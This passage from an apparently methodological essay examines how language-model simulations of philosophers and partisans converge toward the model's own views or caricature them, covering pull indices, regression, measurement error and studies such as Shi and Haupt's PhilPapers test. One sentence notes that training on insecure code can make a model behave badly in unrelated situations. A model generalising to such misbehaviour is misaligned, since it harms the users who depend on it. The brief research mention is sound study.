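The pull index becomes unstable when d is close to g. If a thinker has a label of +1 and the model has a default lean of +1.1, an answer of +1.3 gives a pull of 3 and an answer of +0.7 gives −3, although both are only 0.3 from the label. The index is undefined when d equals g, as it does for A in the caricature case.

Psychologists who study advice have the same difficulty. They ask people for an estimate, show them someone else's, and divide the change in their estimate by the initial gap between the two. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) argue in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling* that such ratios pose several measurement problems, and they recommend regression instead.

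A simpler repair is to give more weight to thinkers whose labels are far from the default:

pooled pull = Σ(s − g)(d − g) / Σ(d − g)²

In the first case in the table, this gives (0.2 + 5.4) / (1 + 9) = 0.56. The pooled figure no longer becomes extremely large when one label is near the default lean, but it still can't distinguish between the causes. For the compressed answers it is 0.4, even though the default lean did not affect them.

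### Many questions

With answers to many questions, an experimenter can estimate the influence of the labels and of the default lean at the same time:

s = a + b·g + c·d + error

The coefficient b is how much the simulated answer rises when the label rises by one point and the default lean stays the same. If b is below 1, the simulated thinkers differ less than the real ones, and if it is above 1, the model exaggerates their differences. The coefficient c is how much the answer rises when the default lean rises by one point and the label stays the same. If c is above 0, the answers follow the model's own position as well as the thinker's. The constant a accounts for any shift that is the same on every question, such as a general tendency to call things permissible.

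A model that moved every thinker halfway to its default lean would have b = 0.5 and c = 0.5. A model that halved every position would also have b = 0.5, but c would be 0. When a model both moves positions toward its default and shrinks them, b and c add up to less than 1. For example, moving each thinker 37.5% of the way to the default and then shrinking the result by a fifth would give b = 0.5 and c = 0.3.

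Psychologists use a similar approach, the truth and bias model, to study how people judge one another. Mogami (2021) applied it to American partisans in *Judging Out-Party Political Attitudes*. Democrats and Republicans both showed negative projection when they judged the other party's attitudes, although Republicans' judgements followed the truth more closely than Democrats' did. A language model could make the same kind of mistake by assuming that Burke opposed whatever the model favours, which would put c below 0.

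The regression works only if the default lean varies across questions. If the lean were +1 on every question, a model that adds 0.5 to every answer regardless of its own view (a = 0.5, c = 0) would give the same answers as a model with a pull toward its own view (a = 0, c = 0.5). On a question where the lean is −1, the first model would raise the answers by 0.5 and the second would lower them by 0.5. This is the statistical reason for including questions like the one about killing a patient for organs.

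The default lean also must not track the labels. If a study simulated only utilitarians and the model always agreed with them, g and d would rise and fall together, and a simulated Bentham that only repeated the model's own views would look just like an accurate one. Simulating rival thinkers prevents this, because both are compared with the same default lean. If their labels are equal and opposite on every question, such as +1.5 and −1.5, the correlation between g and d is zero.

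Using several models provides another source of variation. Suppose two models simulate Aquinas on the same question. Their default leans are +1 and −1, and their simulated answers are −0.5 and −1.5. The label is the same for both, so it drops out when one answer is subtracted from the other:

c = (−0.5 + 1.5) / (1 + 1) = 0.5

This comparison needs no expert label, which makes it especially useful on questions where specialists disagree. But it assumes that the two models know Aquinas about equally well and differ mainly in their own views. Testing a single pair of models isn't enough to establish that, so the comparison should cover many questions and, if possible, models from more than two developers.

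### Why a perfect simulation can look compressed

Expert labels contain mistakes, and random mistakes make b too small. Suppose the thinkers' true positions have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, and the specialists' errors have a variance of 0.25. The reliability of the labels is the share of their variance that is real:

reliability = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8

Suppose a simulation reproduces every true position perfectly. With g as the only predictor, b is the covariance of the answers and the labels divided by the variance of the labels, which is 1 / 1.25, or 0.8. The simulation appears to have lost a fifth of the differences between thinkers because a label far from the average is often there partly because of error, and the true position tends to be a little less extreme.

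Dividing b by the reliability corrects it, and 0.8 / 0.8 gives the right answer of 1. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they have measured an exposure such as diet inaccurately. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* reports that nutritional studies usually base the correction on repeated measurements of some participants.

Independent labels from several specialists serve the same purpose. If the labels from every pair of specialists correlate at r, the average of n specialists' labels has a reliability of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With five specialists and a correlation of 0.44, the reliability is 2.2 / 2.76, or about 0.8.

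Adding d to the regression makes the bias harder to predict. *Interactions between latent variables in count regression models* points out that bias can go in any direction when several predictors contain errors, and that even one unreliable predictor can distort the coefficient of another. Suppose the simulation is still perfect and the reliability is still 0.8, but the default lean also has a variance of 1 and correlates at 0.5 with the true positions. The regression then gives b = 0.75 and c = 0.125. The positive c wrongly suggests that the simulation is pulled toward the default. It arises because the default lean carries some information about the true positions that the noisy labels have lost.

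To correct this, the experimenter should subtract the error variance, 0.25, from the variance of the labels and then solve for both coefficients, which gives b = 1 and c = 0. Dividing b by 0.8 isn't enough, because it raises b only to 0.94 and leaves c at 0.125. If the labels and the default lean are uncorrelated, there is no false pull and division is enough, which is another advantage of choosing rivals whose labels mirror each other.

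A related problem affects gap ratios when the experimenter keeps only questions on which the labels are far apart. Some of these labels are far apart because of errors, so even a perfect simulation will have a ratio below 1. One remedy is to choose the questions using labels from half the specialists and score the answers against labels from the other half.

These corrections assume that errors are as likely to go up as down. That isn't true at the ends of the scale, where experts can only err toward the middle. People's own answers shift in a similar way. Epstein (2025) examined 70,514 pairs of answers from three surveys that questioned the same people twice. The second answer tended to move away from the nearer end of the scale by more than random error could explain.

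The same limit applies to simulated answers. If the experts place two thinkers at +2 and −2, the gap ratio can't exceed 1, so that question can reveal convergence but not caricature. Questions with labels of +1 and −1 can reveal both, so a study needs a good number of them.

### How certain the scores are

Eight thinkers and 20 questions give 160 simulated answers, but these are not 160 independent pieces of evidence. A poor persona prompt for Aquinas would affect all 20 of his answers, and an oddly worded question would affect all eight thinkers. A mixed-effects regression allows for this by adding one term for each thinker, u<sub>i</sub>, and one for each question, v<sub>j</sub>:

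s<sub>ij</sub> = a + b·g<sub>ij</sub> + c·d<sub>j</sub> + u<sub>i</sub> + v<sub>j</sub> + error

Rebholz (2023) used the same structure for advice, with separate terms for the people and the tasks.

For a single model, the default lean has only 20 values, one for each question, so the precision of c depends mainly on the number of questions. Suppose the pull varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error of its average is then 0.4 / √20, or about 0.09, which gives a margin of roughly 0.18 either way. Adding questions would reduce this margin, but asking each question 100 times would not, because repetition removes only the random variation between draws.

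An alternative is to resample the data. The experimenter draws eight thinkers and 20 questions at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the scores, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results shows how much the scores depend on which thinkers and questions the study happened to include. This range is rough with only four thinkers on each side, so it also makes sense to recalculate the scores with each thinker left out in turn. If the gap ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.9 without Aquinas, the study has mostly found a problem with its simulation of Aquinas.

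When specialists are split between two readings of a thinker, as they are over Aquinas's position on the embryo, researchers should calculate the scores twice, once with each reading's label. If a pull toward the model's own view appears under only one reading, the result depends on that reading.

Researchers also need to record how consistent the simulated answers are. In the study by Bang and colleagues, opinions on unrelated issues were too strongly correlated, and raising the randomness of the answers or asking for diversity seemed to help. But on one of the models, these changes made the answers less stereotyped only by making them more random. When asked twice, the simulated people were only 33–59% as reliable as real people.

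### Comparing whole distributions

Two simulations with the same average can still give very different answers. To compare whole distributions, researchers use measures such as total variation and the Wasserstein distance.

Total variation is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities, ignoring their signs. It is the share of the answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, also counts how many steps along the scale those answers would have to move. In this invented example, specialists are evenly divided between +1 and +2:

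| | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Simulation X | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Simulation Y | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

For both simulations, total variation is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. For X, half of the answers must move two steps, from 0 to +2, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5 × 2 = 1. For Y, half must move four steps, so the distance is 2. Y is the worse simulation because it puts the thinker on the wrong side half the time. Only the Wasserstein distance reflects this.

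When both sets have the same number of answers, the Wasserstein distance is easy to compute by sorting each set from lowest to highest, pairing the answers in order, and averaging the absolute differences within each pair. *Shachi* (2025), a toolkit for simulating groups of people, compares distributions of scores this way.

A gap ratio for distributions is the Wasserstein distance between simulated A and simulated B divided by the distance between the specialists' labels for A and for B. If one thinker's answers are all at or above the other's, this equals the ordinary gap ratio. But distances have no sign, so they can't show whether the answers moved toward or away from the default lean.

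Distances such as total variation are also never below zero, so small samples tend to look different even when they come from the same distribution. Two sets of five answers drawn from the same fifty-fifty distribution have an average total variation of about 0.25. With only five specialists per thinker, a simulation that scored 0.25 might be perfect.

Models can also state a distribution directly. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models' answers with those of real survey respondents on a measure where 0 means identical distributions. On questions from the World Values Survey, models that produced valid output scored about 0.04 when asked for the whole distribution, compared with 0.23 to 0.38 when asked for one answer at a time. An experimenter could likewise ask for the probability that Mill would give each answer, but the model would then be answering as a scholar of Mill. A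 good result would show that the model knows Mill's views, though the simulated Mill that a student talks to might still drift toward the default.

### CoMPosT, an earlier test for caricature

All of these scores depend on expert labels or on comparisons between models. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposes a test for caricature that needs neither. It studies simulations of social groups and defines a caricature as an answer that both sets the persona apart (individuation) and exaggerates its defining features at the expense of the topic.

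The test compares three sets of texts: the model's answers on a topic as the persona, its answers on the same topic as an unspecified "person", and what it says as the persona when given no topic. The first step is to train a classifier to distinguish the persona's answers from the unspecified person's. If the classifier does no better than chance, there is no caricature.

For the second step, Cheng and colleagues found the words that best distinguish the texts with only a persona from those with only a topic. They used the embeddings of these words to define a line running from the topic to the persona, and measured how closely each text aligned with it:

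exaggeration = (simulation − topic only) / (persona only − topic only)

The formula has the same form as the pull index. A score of 0 means the answer reads like anyone's answer on the topic, and 1 means it reads like the persona talking about no specific topic. GPT-4 was most prone to caricature when simulating political and marginalised groups, and when the topics were general and uncontroversial. For example, when it was asked to discuss computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it wrote mainly about identity.

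A simulated Kant who answers a question about phone records with a lecture on the categorical imperative would probably score high for caricature. But CoMPosT responds to vocabulary, and a simulation can use a thinker's vocabulary while getting his verdict wrong. If the simulated Kant gave the model's default verdict in Kantian language, the classifier would easily distinguish him from an unspecified person. CoMPosT can therefore miss convergence completely, and might even report caricature when the simulated thinker's position has converged on the model's.

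*Who Holds the Pen?* (Lamia, Hossain and Khan, 2025) applied the method to retellings of 197 events from 2000 to early 2025. GPT-4o described each event from the perspectives of someone directly affected and someone further removed. For example, when Illinois governor George Ryan commuted 167 death sentences in 2003, the simulated relative of a murder victim felt that justice had been erased, while the simulated reform advocate praised the decision as an act of moral courage.

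The classifier distinguished both kinds of persona from neutral accounts more than 92% of the time. The exaggeration score averaged 0.458 for directly affected personas and 0.384 for the others, a moderate difference that was unlikely to be due to chance. Lamia and colleagues read this as a sign of caricature but acknowledge that the score may count an elaborate or emotional style as exaggeration.

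The bigger difficulty is that there were no accounts from real people to compare with the simulated ones. A real survivor of a mine collapse would also talk more about personal experience than a government official would, so some of the difference between the two scores could be accurate. Scoring real statements from survivors and victims' relatives in the same way would show how much. For Kant or Mill, the comparison could use passages from their own works on a related topic, in modern translation where needed so that old-fashioned wording doesn't affect the score.

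## A full case: 277 simulated philosophers

Shi and Haupt ran the closest existing test of simulated thinkers, comparing seven models with 277 living philosophers who had answered the same questions.

The questions come from the PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. Its organisers first ran it in 2009 with 30 questions, then expanded it to 100 for the second round in late 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers to the second round, and 1,785 completed the survey. The questions include whether capital punishment is permissible, whether God exists, and whether a person would survive having their mind uploaded. Philosophers can accept a view, lean toward it, lean against it or reject it, and agnostic answers count as neutral. None of the questions comes from a non-Western tradition, so results based on the survey are weak evidence of how well a model would simulate non-Western philosophers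 such as Confucius.

### From profile to score

Shi and Haupt took the 277 philosophers from PhilPeople, a website with profiles of philosophers. Each persona prompt listed the philosopher's university, the place and year of their doctorate, up to five specialities and up to eight other interests. The model then answered one question at a time by choosing from the survey's options, without explaining its choice.

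The prompts left out the philosophers' names, so the models had to guess each person's views from something like a CV. This limits what the results can show about historical thinkers, because a model asked to play Aquinas by name can draw on everything it has learned about him. The task here was closer to asking what a Dominican friar teaching theology in Paris around 1270 would have thought.

Shi and Haupt scored "reject" as 0, "lean against" as 0.25, "agnostic" as 0.5, "lean toward" as 0.75 and "accept" as 1. They measured disagreement on each question by the variance of these scores. The variance is 0 if every philosopher gives the same answer, about 0.06 if half lean toward a view and half lean against it, and 0.25 if half accept it and half reject it. When a question had more than two options, they kept only the option whose scores varied most.

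### Too little disagreement and too much stereotype

The table gives the main results. One of the seven models is a version of Llama that Shi and Haupt trained further on philosophers' answers. The "strongest link" column shows the highest correlation between any feature of a philosopher's background and any position. The errors run from 0 to 1.

| Source | Variance per question | Strongest link | Error, applied ethics | Error, philosophy of religion |
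|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 277 philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.028 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

For every model, the simulated philosophers disagreed less than the real ones. The standard deviation was 0.25 for the real philosophers and 0.16 to 0.21 for the simulated ones, or about 65–83% as large. On 10 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher.

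Shi and Haupt's project page gives slightly different variances, 0.071 for the philosophers and 0.020 to 0.040 for the models, because there they kept the option that most people had answered instead of the one that varied most. The philosophers varied more than the models under either rule.

The problem persists in stronger models released since then. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated survey respondents based on GPT-5.4 gave moderately accurate averages, but their answers still varied too little.

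The models also tied philosophers' views too closely to their specialities. In the full survey of 1,785 philosophers, the strongest correlation between background and position was 0.29, between specialising in metaphysics and holding a strongly realist view of what metaphysics studies. In GPT-5.1's answers, specialising in the philosophy of biology correlated at 0.93 with the "biological view" of personal identity, which says that a person is a living organism, but the full survey found no significant link between the two. High correlations arise by chance more easily in a small sample, so the fairest comparison is with the 277 real philosophers, whose strongest correlation was 0.57, still much lower than 0.93.

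GPT-5.1's next strongest link, at 0.89, was between specialists in logic and "logicism", the view that mathematics reduces to logic. The models may have been matching words as much as predicting opinions. An experimenter could check this by renaming the options, for example by calling the biological view "animalism", its other common name. Renaming would also help with a simulated Kant, which might choose any answer containing the word "duty".

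The models also exaggerated a difference between specialists in ancient philosophy and other philosophers. In the full survey, the specialists were 26 percentage points more likely to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason (how people reason about what to do). In the models' answers, the difference averaged 69 points, a gap ratio of more than 2.5.

Convergence means low variance across all the philosophers, and caricature means an exaggerated difference between specialists and everyone else. Both can occur on the same question, as this invented example with 100 philosophers shows.

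| | Real philosophers | Simulated philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists who accept the view | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Others who accept it | 36 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Difference between the groups | 20 points | 100 points |
| Variance across all 100 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The simulation has removed the disagreement within each group, which lowers overall variance even though the groups have moved apart. A study of four natural law theorists and four utilitarians should therefore report both the spread within each school and the distance between schools.

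### Moral and religious questions

Shi and Haupt measured accuracy by comparing each simulated answer with the real philosopher's answer to the same question. They squared the errors, averaged them and took the square root. An error of 0.25 is one step on the answer scale, such as from "lean toward" to "accept".

The models did best on the philosophy of science, with an error of 0.193. Applied ethics came twelfth of 14 fields, at 0.265, and the philosophy of religion came last, at 0.368. The error was 0.402 on capital punishment, 0.452 on which argument for God's existence is strongest, and 0.485 on whether the philosopher would choose to be immortal. Shi and Haupt suggest that answers to such questions depend on personal convictions, which a professional profile doesn't reveal.

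The 0.265 for applied ethics may be too low. The seven models' separate errors in that field, in the table above, average 0.37. Shi and Haupt presumably combined the results differently for the ranking.

A baseline that gave every philosopher the average human answer would have an error equal to the standard deviation of the real answers. No question had a human variance above 0.17, so the baseline's error could not exceed about 0.41. The models did worse than this on immortality, the arguments for God, capitalism versus socialism, and whether contradictions can be true. On capital punishment, they beat the baseline by a very small margin, if at all.

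Llama 3.1 8B shows why variance alone is a poor measure of quality. Its variance of 0.042 was almost the closest to the real philosophers', but it often gave individual philosophers the wrong views. Its errors on applied ethics and religion were the largest of any model.

### Whether the models are to blame

Shi and Haupt ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model always give its most probable answer. They chose this setting to separate what the models had learned from random variation, but it could produce both convergence and caricature even in a model that had learned the facts.

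In the invented example, 60% of specialists and 40% of other philosophers accept the view. Suppose a model has no other information that distinguishes one philosopher from another, so it assigns "accept" a probability of 60% for each specialist and 40% for everyone else. At temperature 0 it always gives the most probable answer, so all 10 simulated specialists would accept the view and the other 90 would reject it, as in the simulated column of the table.

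This could explain much of the result for ancient philosophy. About 39% of all philosophers in the full survey favoured the Aristotelian account, so with a lead of 26 points, most specialists probably favoured it. It can't explain the result for the philosophy of biology. Only 19% of philosophers favoured the biological view, and specialists did not differ significantly from the rest. A model relying on these figures would have assigned the biological view to almost nobody. GPT-5.1 assigned it mainly to the specialists, which looks like a real stereotype.

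Shi and Haupt leave the effect of temperature to future work. Sampling each answer repeatedly at a normal temperature, or reading the probability the model gives each option, would show how much of the collapse remains.

The human data are also sparse. About 81% of the philosophers' answers are missing, leaving an average of 19 per philosopher and 53 per question. Shi and Haupt assume that philosophers skip questions outside their expertise, regardless of their views on them. But every participant received at least 50 questions, so some of the missing answers may have been given but not made public. If philosophers mainly publish their firmest views, the variance among the real philosophers will look too high. The models also answered many questions for which the philosopher has no recorded answer, so calculating both variances from the same philosopher-question pairs would be fairer.

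The models' answers have gaps too. About half the scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 are missing, even though both models always replied in a readable form. One likely reason is that Shi and Haupt kept only one option per question. If they were tracking functionalism about consciousness, a reply that accepted only dualism might have received no score, so the disagreement between the two views would not have counted.

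Missing answers may also explain another of their findings. They looked for the underlying dimensions along which philosophers disagree, and the six largest explained 22.4% of the variation among the real philosophers but 28–34% among the simulated ones. They took this as a sign that the models reduce disagreement to fewer dimensions. In the full survey, however, the six largest explained at least 29%. The organisers' statistical method of filling in missing answers may have raised that figure, so the two analyses aren't fully comparable. Still, the 22.4% could be low because so many answers are missing.

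Some of the specialist groups have fewer than five members, and in a group of four, one person's answer changes the result by 25 points. Specialists in ancient philosophy were only 1.9 points more likely than others among the 277 to favour the Aristotelian account, and Shi and Haupt list the link as possibly spurious. The 26-point difference in the full survey suggests that the link is real and that the models exaggerate it.

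An earlier version of the paper described the collapse as "driven in part by" such specialist effects. The April 2026 abstract says "associated in part with", which is more accurate. To show that specialities drive the collapse, Shi and Haupt would have to change or remove the speciality in each prompt and compare the answers.

The experiment's biggest gap for studying projection is that it did not record the models' default leans. Variance can fall because answers move toward the model's own view, toward the midpoint or toward whatever most philosophers think. The answers suggest that the cause differs between models. Mistral answered "agnostic" 54% of the time, which looks like compression toward the midpoint. Qwen chose "lean toward" about as often, which looks more like a habit of mild agreement. Recording the default leans would take only 100 more questions per model, asked without a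 philosopher to play. The post *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* put survey questions to GPT-4o and four other models in this way.

### A study that seems to disagree

In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Michele Pizzochero and Giorgia Dellaferrera simulated 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science with GPT-3.5-turbo. Their conclusion was much more favourable. They reported that the simulated population's views were, on average, very similar to the real one's.

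Each person rated 30 statements about science from 0 to 100. The simulated average for a statement typically differed from the real average by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 points for philosophers. OpenAI released the model before the human survey came out, so the model could not have memorised the results.

But Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also found the narrow spread that Shi and Haupt describe. The standard deviations of people's ratings were larger than those of the simulated ratings by an average of 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. People's ratings were often spread evenly over the scale or clustered at one end, whereas the simulated ratings formed a bell curve around a central value.

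Both results can hold because populations with the same average can have very different spreads. If three people rate a statement 20, 60 and 100, and their simulations rate it 58, 60 and 62, both averages are 60. The simulations look perfect if we compare only the averages, even though their ratings have almost completely converged. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) separates studies that check answers person by person from those that compare overall distributions, and treats how attitudes vary together as a further question. Shi and Haupt did not report how close the models' averages were, so their findings don't contradict the favourable ones.

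The two studies found similar results on how attitudes fit together. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera measured whether people who agreed with statements supporting scientific realism also rejected the opposing ones. On a coherence scale from 0 to 50, simulated physicists scored 7.7 points higher than real ones, and simulated philosophers scored 5 points higher. The format may have contributed, because the model gave all 30 ratings in one reply and could keep each consistent with the earlier ones.

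Their claim that a human judge would probably fail to tell the real physicists from the simulated ones goes too far. It rests on overlapping error bars, but the bars show how much individuals differ, so they can overlap even when the averages are far apart. On the statement that general relativity is a tool for making predictions, not the revelation of an underlying order of nature, the two groups' averages were 24.6 points apart and the bars still overlapped.

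The prompts also made the philosophers easier to simulate by stating each one's position in the debate, such as structural realism, which comes close to supplying some of the answers. The physicists' averages were about as accurate without that help, but Pizzochero and Dellaferrera acknowledge that the match for individuals can be limited.

### What fine-tuning changed

Shi and Haupt tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B by training it further on answers from the 2009 survey. They took 3,434 answers from 226 philosophers and paired each with its opposite, such as "accept" with "reject". They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer in each pair by minimising this loss:

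loss = −log σ(β [log(p<sub>new</sub>(real) / p<sub>old</sub>(real)) − log(p<sub>new</sub>(opposite) / p<sub>old</sub>(opposite))])

p<sub>old</sub> and p<sub>new</sub> are the probabilities of an answer under the model before and after training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the real answer gains probability relative to its opposite. The constant β, which is 0.1 in this study, controls how close the new model stays to the old one.

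Training made the correlations between the simulated philosophers' answers more realistic. Real philosophers who think the mind is physical also tend to be atheists, for example, with a correlation of about 0.52. Shi and Haupt calculated such correlations for all pairs of questions and compared the distribution of their strengths with the distribution among real philosophers. The difference between the two distributions, where 0 means identical, fell from 0.155 to 0.062 with training.

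This measure shows whether the model has about the right number of strong and weak links, but not whether those links connect the right questions. When Shi and Haupt compared the links pair by pair, the correlation between the fine-tuned model's links and the real ones was only 0.083, up from 0.064. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest correlation, at 0.156.

Meanwhile, the answers to individual questions became less varied. Llama gave all the philosophers the same answer on 7 questions before the training and on 15 afterwards. The diversity of answers about abortion fell by 41%, but answers about environmental ethics became more diverse.

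Shi and Haupt suggest that the model may have overfitted a small dataset, or that DPO may teach it a single "correct" position for each question. The 2009 data also lacked explicit details of the philosophers' backgrounds. If the training prompts lacked them too, the model could not learn which philosophers disagreed. For example, if eight philosophers accepted a view and two rejected it, the model would train on the same prompt ten times and learn that "accept" is usually right. At temperature 0, it would then give that answer for every philosopher.

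The fine-tuned model's errors fit this explanation. They fell from 0.54 to 0.25 on applied ethics and from 0.69 to 0.32 on the philosophy of religion, as one would expect if it had learned the majority answers. All 30 questions from 2009 reappeared in 2020, so the model had also been trained on some of the test questions.

Shi and Haupt label one version of Llama "base" in these results. They appear to mean the model before this fine-tuning, because its scores match those they give elsewhere for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B as both a base model and a chat model. The version they tested replied with only a formatted list, as instructed, about 94% of the time, which suggests that it was the chat model. If so, both the "base" version and the fine-tuned one had already been through assistant training, and comparing them can't show whether that training causes convergence.

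## Comparing retrained, base and chat models

An experimenter can test whether assistant training makes simulated thinkers converge by comparing a chat model with the base model it came from. To help locate the cause, the experimenter can also retrain a model until its default moral leaning changes and check whether the characters it plays change too, or use a model whose training text contains nothing modern.

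### Retraining the default lean

The clearest early evidence of projection came from retraining. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had a model write life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic characters. The instructions included the party's position on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, so ignorance of a character's beliefs probably doesn't explain the results. A "default agent" was told only "You are an American", which leaves out politics but isn't quite neutral.

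One Republican, one Democrat and the default agent took turns speaking in each debate. Before the debate and after every round, the researchers asked each character to rate how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. They left the ratings out of the conversation so the characters could not react to them. They held 40 debates per topic, with different characters each time. The main results came from GPT-3.5.

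The default agent's ratings barely changed, and the partisans' ratings moved toward the default agent's, mostly in the first round. On three topics the default agent sided with the Democrats, and the Republicans moved far from their original position. On illegal immigration, where the default agent favoured neither side, the partisans moved toward the middle.

The drift continued when Taubenfeld and colleagues removed the default agent, and also when they had simulated Republicans debate only one another, which suggests that the debaters were not simply accommodating opposing views. The simulated Republicans became more moderate, whereas in a study of real people that the researchers cite, groups of like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters in England became more polarised.

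The debates alone could not rule out compression, in which agents move toward the midpoint of the scale rather than toward the model's default lean. If the default agent scores 8, a Republican agent that moves from 2 to 4 has moved closer to both. Changing the default lean separates the two explanations because the midpoint stays the same.

For this step the researchers used Mistral 7B, a small open model. They put 100 political questions to a partisan character, collected 20 answers to each, and trained the model to predict those 2,000 answers. Then they repeated the debates with the original characters. After the model was trained on Republican answers, all three speakers, including the Democrat, rated climate change as less serious than before, and their ratings for illegal immigration rose. Training on Democratic answers had the opposite effect.

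Stronger training shifted the model's moral lean further but reduced its general knowledge. The default agent's final rating of racism fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how many of the model's weights the training could change. At 1.9, the model's score on a general knowledge test had dropped from 59% to 49%. Adding a stage of direct preference optimization lowered the rating to 0.4 and left the test score at 57%. That would make it the better method for simulating thinkers, because a model that has lost some of its knowledge might play every thinker badly.

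Compression cannot explain why a Democratic character's ratings follow the model's new political lean. Projection could, but the training may also have shifted the default agent and the characters together, without one causing the other, because a model trained on 2,000 Republican answers becomes more likely to produce Republican sentences in any voice.

Inoculation prompting, a technique that Marks and colleagues describe, could help here. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, but not if the training prompts ask for insecure code, presumably because writing it is then evidence only that the Assistant follows instructions. An experimenter could train two copies of a model on the same utilitarian answers, one with plain prompts and one with prompts that say "answer as a committed utilitarian". Only the first copy's default lean should move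 much. If the simulated Aquinas becomes more permissive only in the first copy, the change in lean explains this better than exposure to utilitarian sentences does.

### Why some simulated rivals move apart

Later experiments only partly match these results. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) ran similar three-way debates on five newer models and had a separate model score each statement. Republican characters again drifted toward the neutral and Democratic ones, which mostly kept their positions. But in debates between members of one party, characters sometimes became more extreme, as people do.

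Several changes might explain the difference. Bandaru and colleagues gave the characters a specific policy question instead of a broad topic, and told the partisans to win over the neutral speaker. They also scored what the characters said in the debate, whereas Taubenfeld and colleagues used ratings the characters gave in private. Even announcing the closing statements moved Republican characters toward Democratic positions in their final turn, so the measured drift depends partly on how a debate ends.

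Two studies from 2026 found that simulated rivals were far apart or moved further apart. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, the gap between how warmly simulated partisans felt about the two parties was 15 points larger than in the survey they were based on. Every simulated Democrat and Republican called members of the other party hypocritical, selfish and mean. Both results came before the characters had interacted with anyone. When they later joined a simulated social network, those with full descriptions formed almost no ties across party lines.

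In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposed beliefs about a research question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and had them analyse the same data. Each agent worked alone for ten rounds, fitting ten statistical models per round, and then chose one result to report. The two sides' results were nearly identical in the first round. The gap grew with each round, and grew again when the agents chose what to report.

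On immigration, the agents understated how far human research teams with opposed views differed in their estimated effects, with a final gap 72% as large. But they exaggerated the difference in statistical significance, where their gap was about nine times the human one. The agents still disagreed, though by less, when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real link between immigration and welfare attitudes.

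| Study | Task | What the characters read between answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Debate a broad topic | Other speakers' arguments | Drift toward the default agent |
| Bandaru and colleagues | Debate a policy question | Other speakers' arguments | Republicans drift toward the others, but allies sometimes become more extreme |
| *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* | Rate the two parties | Nothing, and the full description comes with every question | Further apart than real partisans from the start |
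| Miao and colleagues | Analyse data alone | Their own earlier work | Move apart over ten rounds |

The table suggests that a character's views become less extreme when it sees a rival's arguments and more extreme when it sees its own earlier work. This is only a guess, because the studies also differed in their models, topics and character descriptions. Some descriptions in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* included lines such as "You hate Donald Trump", which almost dictates the answer about the other party.

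An experimenter could keep the model and the questions fixed and vary only what each simulated thinker reads. Bentham would answer once alone, once after rereading his own earlier answers, and once after reading Aquinas. The experimenter would score the first set of answers for convergence, and use the other two to see how much a classroom debate between the thinkers increases or reduces it.

### Three base models and their chat versions

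*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of three models, Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Olmo 3. The models answered 59 questions about economic inequality that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans in 2019. They answered as a member of the general public and as members of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes.

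The models answered each question 100 times in their own words, without being shown the answer options, and a judging model matched each reply to one of the four options. This gave each group a distribution of answers. For each of the 15 pairs of groups, the researchers measured the distance between the answer distributions and divided it by the distance between the same two groups in the survey.

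| Model | Distance between groups (people = 1) | Match with the human pattern of distances | Overlap in wording between replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-14B, chat | 2.24 | 0.54 | 0.238 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Olmo 3 7B, chat | 2.01 | 0.35 | 0.142 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.020 |
| Olmo 3 32B, chat | 2.06 | 0.59 | 0.159 |

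The third column is a rank correlation, which is high when groups that are far apart in the survey are also far apart in the model. The last column is the share of two-word phrases that two replies to the same question have in common, averaged over all pairs of replies. The chat models' replies overlapped 8 to 14 times as much as the base models' replies, even though the researchers had raised the chat models' randomness setting to 1.5 to encourage variety.

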